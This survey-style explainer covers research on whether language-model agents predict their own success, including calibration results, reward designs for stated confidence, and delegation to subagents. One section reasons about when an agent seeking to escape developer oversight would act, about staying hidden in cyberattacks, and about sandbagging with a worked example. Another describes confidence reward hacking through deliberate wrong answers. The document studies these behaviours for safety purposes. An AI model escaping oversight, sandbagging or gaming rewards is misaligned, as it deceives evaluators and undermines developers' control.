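*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = [(1 − *t*) / *t*] × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

Any cut-off between 0 and 1 makes the right-hand side positive as long as the previous difference was positive, so the value always rises with profit. Therefore, only the first step could have shown the models to be irrational, and it was fairly easy to pass. The model wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, so the estimate was already in its context when it decided. And if a model accepts nearly every contract, a very low cut-off will predict nearly all of its decisions.

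The risk aversion could also have other explanations. The prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which by itself would push the cut-off above 0.5. A high cut-off also partly corrects for inflated estimates, so it can raise profit even for a model that is indifferent to risk. The stakes never changed, so the game doesn't test whether models adjust their cut-off to the cost of failure. In the experiment described earlier, where the penalty did vary, models almost never declined.

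### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per bug. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 of the 500 tasks.

They expected the estimates to improve as models became familiar with a task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than first estimates did for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

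The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below its starting value. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups. But it kept rising on the tasks they would fail, and the gap closed. An operator who wanted to stop failing runs early would therefore have had a better signal from these models near the beginning of a run than near the end. Several of the models ranked tasks much better again after submitting a solution and reflecting on it.

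Researchers who measure confidence during a run need to control for the run's length. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that successful and failed attempts differ systematically in length. If researchers pool estimates from all steps, a baseline that uses only the step number can perform as well as a real signal. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing tasks at the same step.

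### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, predicted their success no better than the other models, and sometimes worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to calibrate their confidence and change course. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If that training taught models about their own limits in general, reasoning models should have predicted their success better than the others.

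The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, however. The models differ in size, data and many other details, and models without reasoning have usually had some reinforcement learning too. GPT-5.1 appears twice, with reasoning on and off, but that compares two settings of one trained model. A reward for correct answers also doesn't directly improve a model's reports about itself.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closer to comparing a model before and after training. It tested the small open model Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version that other researchers had trained further for work in a computer terminal. *Tmax* (2026) describes that training as reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the outcome. Each model estimated its chance of success on each task five times before starting, and Suvarna and colleagues measured its true success rate over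 up to 32 attempts. They also tested GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

| Model | TBLite: stated | TBLite: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: stated | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |

The stated confidence figures are the success rates plus the published overconfidence, so they are approximate. Training cut overconfidence by 16 points on TBLite, with 13 of those points coming from solving more tasks and three from lower estimates. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, about ten of 17 points came from solving more tasks and the rest from lower estimates. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether training improved the model's ranking of tasks by how likely it was to solve them.

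On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### A second agent as the judge

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. A second agent running on the same model, not the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work, it could read the project's code but not run it. During the work, it read the record of the run so far. Afterwards, it saw only the finished change, applied to the code. The table gives its average estimates.

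| Model | Solved | Before | At 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the run, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier study had grown more confident. The fall did almost nothing to predict whether a task would succeed, because estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. Confidence rose sharply again when the judge saw the finished change without the struggle that led to it.

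Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite trends. A model partway through a task may rate its own steps as progress, while an outside judge may find errors and dead ends in them. Kaddour and colleagues also told the judge to look for signs of confusion. The models and task difficulty differed too, so the cause isn't clear.

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished change, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a change looks plausible. In one example, the judge estimating before the work gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer of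 the finished change found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the change failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT lowered its estimates equally for good and bad changes, so simply rescaling its original estimates would have worked better. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad changes, though again the difference was not statistically significant.

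Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99% before the work, so under the terms of the contract game it would have accepted nearly every task. With 22 successes and 78 failures, it would have lost about $0.56 per contract.

### Underconfidence on easier tasks

Models are sometimes underconfident. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of solving 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set on which they solved 75% to 81% of tasks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini were underconfident by 13 to 17 points. The next table compares three models' estimates from *MarketBench* with the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected before the models started work.

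| Model | SWE-bench Lite: stated | SWE-bench Lite: solved | SWE-bench Pro: stated | SWE-bench Pro: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on Pro) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success rates fell by 46 to 59 points from the easier set to the harder one. Claude's estimate fell by 13 points, and the other two models' estimates rose. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the software around the models differed, but it suggests that each model has a habitual level of confidence that changes little with difficulty, and that whether it looks overconfident depends largely on the test.

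Fradkin and Krishnan also put money on the estimates. In a simulated auction, the payment for a task was a random amount between $0 and $1, and a failure cost $2. A program computed the lowest payment at which the model should expect to break even, given its stated chance *p*:

bid = (token cost + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

The model got the task if the payment was above its bid. Ignoring token costs, the bid is below $1 only if *p* is above two-thirds. GPT-5.2's stated *p* averaged 63%, so it won 5.4% of the auctions and earned $0.006 per task. With perfect knowledge of which tasks it could solve, it would have earned $0.385 per task. If it had stated its true pass rate of 81% every time, it would have earned about $0.11, ignoring token costs. To earn the rest, it would have had to distinguish the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

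Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of its auctions and reportedly earned $0.303 per task, the most of any model. That figure looks too high. The model failed about a fifth of the tasks, and if it bid about the same on those as on the others, the $2 penalties would have reduced its earnings to about $0.05 per task.

Models can correct their average confidence when told their record. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its pass rate and past over- or underconfidence on the other tasks. The six models' average estimate rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their pass rate of 79.0%, and the calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. Unlike Sonnet 3.5 in the contract game, these models apparently couldn't rank the tasks well enough for a better average estimate to raise profit.

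How well a model predicts its own success may also depend on what it is asked to rate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' ratings of the effort a task would take predicted success with less calibration error than their stated confidence did, especially on hard tasks.

An agent deciding whether to accept a task also needs to know how many tokens and how much time the attempt will take, and models can underestimate or overestimate these. In the auction study, Gemini 3 Pro expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000, while Claude Opus 4.5 expected 14,800 and used 35,800. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long tasks would take them.

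### Open problems that a model chose for itself

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra is probably the strongest model with a published test of this kind. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each in August 2026 and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded problems that others had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%.

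The AUROC was 0.714, so the ranking contained some information. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The ranking would help a mathematician decide which problem to give the model first, but accepting only those 17 in the contract game would still lose about $0.53 per contract.

Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The model's choice of problems also exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if its estimates were right on average over all conjectures, choosing those with high estimates would favour the ones it had overrated. This selection effect is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, and an agent that chooses its own work would face the same bias.

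### Better prediction in the wrong hands

Barkan and colleagues point out that if someone misuses an agent, or if its own goals are harmful, the ability to predict its failures well makes it more dangerous. During a cyberattack, for example, a failed step can alert the defenders, so an agent that recognises which steps will fail can skip them and stay hidden for longer.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to escape its developers' oversight. Suppose getting caught would be 99 times as bad for it as success would be good. By the accept rule, it should act only if it is more than 99% sure of success. A well-calibrated agent would wait for such an opportunity, perhaps for a long time. An overconfident one might be that sure when its true chance is 50%, and its developers would catch it half the time.

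Overconfidence would also make it easier to detect a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions, believes it can solve 90%, and wants to score 45%. It tries on half of the questions and deliberately fails the rest, expecting to score 0.5 × 90% = 45%, but it scores 0.5 × 60% = 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

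They conclude that poor self-prediction limits several of these risks for now, but that calibration could improve quickly and needs continued testing. This protection is only partial, because an overconfident agent attempts more harmful actions, and even failed attempts can do damage. An attacker who can choose among many targets also needs only a good ranking of them. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra succeeded about three times as often on the problems it rated highest as on the rest, even though its probability estimates were far too high.

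## Training agents to state their chance of success

The agents that overrated their chances on hard tasks had been scored during training on their answers, but mostly not on the probabilities they stated. Several groups began scoring those probabilities too after finding that training on correct answers alone left models overconfident.

### Confidence under a correctness reward

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its output tokens. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally sure of every answer.

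The positive calibration error measures overconfidence. It works like the ordinary calibration error but counts only the bins in which average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. Averaged over five mathematics tests, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, while accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

The published formula makes the positive error one part of the ordinary error, so the positive error can't be larger. Ma and colleagues probably divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins, not by all answers. If so, the rise means the model was further off on the answers it was too sure of, though there may have been fewer such answers than before.

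When an agent has to decide whether to get help, how well its confidence ranks its answers matters as much as its average confidence. The AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token-based confidence, and from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, for confidence the model stated as a number. Yet the positive calibration error of the stated numbers improved from 0.426 to 0.363, so a better calibration score does not rule out a worse ranking.

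Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself causes overconfidence, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much, so the reward allows a policy to settle on one response but doesn't require it.

According to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), more training of the same kind is unlikely to repair the damage. The study tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on judging whether a message was safe. It measured confidence as the probability of the token naming the chosen option, after the model had written out its reasoning.

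Before any training, 64 attempts were sampled per question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of all attempts, depending on the model and task, the chosen option had a probability above 0.99, whether it was right or wrong. Training therefore had almost no attempts with lower confidence to reinforce. A correctness reward is also the same for a right answer given with a probability of 0.6 as for one given with 0.99.

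To find out why the probabilities were so extreme, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The final token seems to copy the conclusion of the preceding text, so its probability reflects how clearly the text points to an option rather than how likely that option is to be right.

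GRPO lowered the calibration error slightly. For the smallest model on the commonsense questions, the error fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points as accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. Nearly all of this improvement came from answering more questions correctly, because a model that is always nearly certain has a calibration error close to its error rate, which was 26.3% after training.

### Rewarding a stated probability

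Most of the remedies ask the model to write its chance of success as a number and then reward the number. Let *c* be that stated chance (in this section it is not the cost of a call), and let *Y* be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Suppose the true success rate is *p*. The average reward is then

1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²
= 1 − *p* + 2*pc* − *c*²
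= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true success rate. If that rate is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43. The trainer doesn't need to know *p*, because rewards based on individual successes and failures average out to the right value over many attempts.

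This result depends on the square. With a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, the average reward is 1 − *p* − (1 − 2*p*)*c*, which is a straight line in *c*. A model with a 30% chance of success would then get the highest average reward by stating 0, and one with a 70% chance by stating 1.

Scoring only the stated chance of success creates a new problem, because the model can change *p*, its actual chance of success. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and states zero earns the full reward of 1 every time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and report that it occurs on real datasets when the reward allows it.

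Damani, Puri and colleagues prevent it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by adding a point for a correct answer, which makes the reward *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)². An honest model then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by answering as well as it can and then stating its real chance of being correct. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Earlier researchers had used the squared error by itself. Tan and colleagues credit RLCR as the first successful use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning and calibration together.

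The balance between the two parts matters. For a question with a 40% chance of success, the next table compares an honest attempt with answering wrong on purpose and stating a chance of zero.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.76 | 1 |
| Correctness plus squared error (RLCR) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the squared error | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0 |

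With double weight on the squared error, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With the logarithmic score, which is ln *c* for a success and ln(1 − *c*) for a failure, the threshold is about 65%. An agent trained this way could look well calibrated on hard questions because it had stopped trying to answer them.

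### RLCR and its rivals

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions each depend on two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence as a number. The table also gives averages over six tests that weren't used in training.

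| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tests: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness had an error rate of 37%, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it claimed near certainty on every question. RLCR corrected this and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed.

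On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's answer-token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated numbers. Someone with access to those probabilities and some labeled examples could have rescaled them without new training. But RLCR did better on unfamiliar tests, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

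Later comparisons confirm the gain in calibration but find a larger loss of accuracy in some models. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Calibration error was 0.34 before training, 0.48 after correctness-only training and 0.22 after RLCR. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55 with correctness-only training and was 0.66 with RLCR. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR therefore avoided the harm from correctness-only training, but the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1% on mathematics after RLCR, compared with 59.5% after correctness-only training.

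Lee and Lee propose RL-ARC, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. A penalty grows with the squared gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. On unfamiliar subjects, calibration error fell further, to 0.17, and AUROC reached 0.69.

Part of that gain may come from a built-in bias towards caution. If both penalties have a weight of λ, some algebra on their formula shows that the best stated chance is

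*p* / (1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*))

With λ at 1, a model that succeeds half the time should state 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so lowering every estimate makes their estimates on those subjects more accurate. It would make the estimates less accurate for an agent that already underrates itself.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between training for correctness and training for calibration. In an overconfident model whose confidence is usually higher on right answers, training that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, while the calibration reward pushes it down. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness score only to the reasoning text and the confidence score only to the stated confidence. Over the five mathematics tests it averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for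 RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error rose to 0.258.

The comparison slightly overstates DCPO's advantage. Asking the correctness-trained model to state a confidence cut its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, so most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from the prompt. DCPO also scores the absolute gap, not the squared one, between the stated chance and a weighted average of the attempt's outcome and the group's success rate. If the two are weighted equally, a model with a true 30% chance of success would score best by stating 15%.

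A trainer may want to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Squared error penalizes a model equally for being 0.4 too high and 0.4 too low. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues compare gives *c*, the stated chance of success, for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The expected reward is still highest when the model states its true chance, *p*, but if *p* is 0.5, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.40, while stating 0.1 lowers it by only 0.11. Tan and colleagues report that models trained on such rewards lean towards underconfidence, relative to the others they tested. This could suit an agent whose failures cause large losses, as in the contract game.

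### Scoring each step against the whole episode

All of these methods score a single answer. An agent that takes dozens of actions needs to know whether the whole attempt will succeed, and several next actions may be equally good. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Ashutosh Hathidara, October 2026) therefore scores the confidence the agent states at each step against the final outcome of the episode.

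The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step it chose one permitted action and estimated, from 0 to 100, the percent chance that the episode would succeed. The reward was based on the squared error between this estimate and the episode's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so every step in an episode had the same label.

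Hathidara first trained the model offline, on recorded episodes of the untrained agent. Half of the reward was for repeating the recorded action, and the rest was for correct format and calibrated confidence. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the outcome from a single step.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
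| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step position and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with position and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

The first two rows overstate the improvement because the untrained model often left out its confidence, and Hathidara scored a missing number as 0.5. On the steps where the untrained model did state its confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. More than half of the gain in ALFWorld and over a quarter of the gain in TextWorld therefore came from stating a number at all. The WebShop figure is based on about 20 successful steps, and its uncertainty range is 0.773 to 0.910.

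In a separate WebShop comparison, the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.502, and training on the task reward alone raised this only to 0.559. Training with six different confidence rewards gave between 0.820 and 0.882. Part of this gap arises because the model trained on the task reward alone stated a usable confidence on only 56% of steps, while the models trained with confidence rewards did so on every step. The shape of the confidence reward made no clear difference. Even the absolute-error reward reached 0.839, although it encourages extreme confidence statements, which AUROC would not detect.

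The third row of the table gives a harder test, a predictor that uses only how far the episode has gone and how much the model wrote. It did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful episodes tend to end early, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. After Hathidara removed what position and length could explain, trained confidence still scored above chance in all three environments. Untrained confidence, with the same correction, scored between 0.479 and 0.534, which is close to chance. Training therefore added some information beyond position and length, though less than a reader would conclude from the headline figures.

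### Token entropy before and after training

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Low average entropy over a step can serve as a sign of confidence without an extra query to the model.

Before training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. In ALFWorld, the untrained model's entropy (0.741) was also a better predictor than the trained model's stated confidence (0.681), so the training would not have helped there if an operator had access to token probabilities.

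Training then damaged the signal. In TextWorld and WebShop, its AUROC fell below 0.5, so the model's text was, if anything, more certain on steps from failed episodes than on steps from successful ones. In ALFWorld, where average entropy fell from 0.145 to 0.025, the signal weakened but still worked. Hathidara attributes the decline to this narrowing of the model's output, which resembles the rise in token confidence under correctness rewards. Here, the reward for repeating recorded actions may have caused much of the narrowing.

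A system that calls for help whenever entropy is high could therefore work well with one version of a model and badly with the next. Its operator would have to retest the entropy signal after each round of training, or use the model's stated chance of success instead.

### Failing tasks and failing attempts

Offline training used one recorded episode per game, so it couldn't show whether the model was recognising a hard task or an attempt that was going badly. Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task, and compared four versions of the confidence reward with a control that rewarded only correct format. Each of the four versions had an extra term to influence the spread of the stated numbers.

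Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but didn't fall in the control. The error fell mostly because the agent learned how rarely it succeeds. Its average stated chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while its actual success rate stayed at about 20%. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful episodes, because failed episodes last longer.

An agent that stated the same low chance of success at every step would have had almost no calibration error. Its Brier score would have been between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the exact success rate, the same range as the four trained agents. On the first three steps, where the step number is little help in predicting success, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant would have, with Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 against 0.151 to 0.162 (lower is better).

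The ranking did improve on those early steps. AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

To find the source of this gain, Hathidara separated two comparisons. The first ranks tasks by their average stated confidence. Its AUROC was already 0.825 before training and rose to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The second, which Hathidara had named in advance as the main test, compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Its AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after, and no version improved on the tasks that could be compared directly.

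The clearest change came at the first step. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave 50 as its chance of success on every one when it always picked its most likely output. Training raised first-step AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Before receiving any feedback from the environment, the agent could now better tell which tasks it would fail.

That helps an agent decide whether to start a task. It helps much less with deciding whether to abandon a struggling attempt and start again, because the agent must then tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. In TextWorld, the trained agent's score at telling such attempts apart did improve on the early steps, by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three. But the control scored about as well over those three steps (0.517, against 0.506 for the trained agent), so the confidence reward may not be the cause.

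Each live version was trained with a single seed, so differences between the four could be chance. The tests of same-task attempts used 7 to 13 tasks per comparison. The paper reports about 100 comparisons, and around five would look significant by luck alone. A 14-billion-parameter version improved by 0.032 in AUROC, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded in under 2% of episodes, too few to measure anything. These results don't show how a much stronger agent would respond to the same training.

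### From a better number to a better decision

None of these experiments let an agent use its trained confidence to choose a tool call or hand a task to someone else. Damani and colleagues came closest to a practical use by sampling several answers to each question and weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a plain majority vote. Hathidara measured what would happen if an operator let through only the most confident steps, but no agent stopped or asked for help. Hathidara's paper also cites a 2026 method by Xuan and colleagues that trains the confidence of tool-using agents, and describes it as scoring whether the current answer or step is correct.

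By a rough estimate from one of Hathidara's measurements, if a person took over the half of the ALFWorld tasks with the lowest early confidence, the agent would solve 36% of the rest before training and 35% to 36% after it. Training didn't improve this kind of hand-off because the untrained agent could already sort the tasks by its chance of success after its first few steps. A hand-off before the first step might gain more from training, but the paper doesn't report that result.

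Calibration can still matter when a program compares the stated chance with a fixed threshold. In the worked example, the helper succeeds 85% of the time and is worth calling when the agent's own chance is below 75%. The untrained agent succeeded on only 56% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, so most tasks should have gone to the helper. An agent that had learned only its low average success rate would correctly delegate them. A harder test would use tasks that the agent solves about 75% of the time on average, with its chance of success above the threshold on some and below it on others, because the average would not show which tasks to delegate.

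An agent may not act on its stated chance of success, even when the number is accurate. The sentences of doubt inserted in earlier experiments produced many calls, but these were mostly targeted no better than at random, and a trained number could be as weakly connected to where help is needed. To measure the benefit, researchers could give the trained agent a helper and compare three ways of choosing which tasks to hand over: a program that reads the stated chance, the agent's own choice, and random selection of the same number of tasks. If the program beat random selection but the agent didn't, the training would have produced a useful estimate that the agent doesn't act on.

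## Handing work to subagents

A calculator gets almost every sum right, so a model deciding whether to use one mainly needs to know how good its own arithmetic is. A subagent is another language model, often a copy of the main one, and it may fail on the same questions. If a model knows 80% of the answers in some field and always gets the rest wrong, it will still score 80% by taking the majority answer from three copies of itself. If each copy instead had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

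A copy can still help because it starts with an empty context, without the main model's earlier mistakes and dead ends, and because several copies can read different files at the same time. But the main model has to explain the task to the subagent and interpret the result, and either step can go wrong.

The basic rule, that a call pays if *q* − *p* > *c*/*V*, can take account of this by splitting *q* into parts. Let *b* be the chance that the main model briefs the subagent properly, *s* the chance that a properly briefed subagent does the work correctly, and *u* the chance that the main model then uses a correct result correctly. If any failure spoils the answer, *q* is the product of the three, and delegation pays only if

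*bsu* − *p* > *c* / *V*

Suppose *s* is 0.90, *p* is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.10. With a perfect handover, the gain is 0.15 and the model should delegate. If *b* and *u* are both 0.95, *q* falls to 0.81 and the gain to 0.06, so the model should do the work itself. If the subagent is a copy that would do no better than the main model, *s* equals *p* and delegation can't raise the success rate at all. (This simple version ignores the chance that the main model notices a bad result and redoes the work.)

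Subagents also use far more tokens than a calculator call. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many. It also cites Anthropic's advice that the expense is justified only for valuable tasks that split into parallel parts.

### How often models start subagents

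*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 160 accounting tasks from the companies Mercor and Ramp, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools and returning their results. The plain harness had no subagents. The richer one let the main model start subagents that could only read files. It also blocked repeated tool calls and checked each call for errors.

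Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, and GLM-5.2 did so nearly as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B did so in only 12% to 13% of runs. Heavy delegation wasn't associated with higher scores. In the richer harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower and GLM-5.2 0.5 points higher. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, improved significantly, from 40.8% to 48.3%.

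Benchek and colleagues conclude that a tendency to delegate is more a trait of the model than a way of raising scores. The two harnesses differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show what the subagents contributed, and Grok may have gained from the other changes. Their analysis of 74 poor runs suggests why subagents might help little. Between 59% and 79% of the three best models' failures were reasoning errors, which extra readers would do little to fix.

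The two weakest models also delegated least, though one would expect them to delegate most if models delegated according to need. But a weak model may gain less from delegating, because its copies are weak too.

How often a model delegates also seems to depend on the software and the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had models review sets of 100 to 519 files in their developers' own harnesses. Claude Fable 5 delegated in 44% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 61%. The three GPT-5.6 models never did, and Grok 4.6 did in 5%. Four open-weight models, all running in Anthropic's Claude Code, delegated in 45% to 74% of runs.

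Claude Opus 5 never delegated either, although its predecessor, Opus 4.8, delegated in more than two-thirds of its accounting runs. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that Claude Code 2.1.219, the version they tested, includes an instruction for Opus 5 not to start subagents unless the user asks. If the report is right, Opus 5 was following its developer's instruction, and its behaviour isn't evidence of how it judges its own ability.

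### Requiring subagents

Smyth and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with six models and 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, they instructed the model to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in the other half to do all the work itself. They had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The table gives results without and then with subagents, and how often each model had delegated when free to choose.

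| Model | Lines read | Planted defects reported | Delegated by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% → 82.6% | 27.7% → 53.7% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% → 98.9% | 69.7% → 95.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% → 97.6% | 54.7% → 75.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% → 86.8% | 44.7% → 58.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.4% → 72.2% | 41.3% → 51.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% → 86.0% | 61.7% → 82.7% | 0% |
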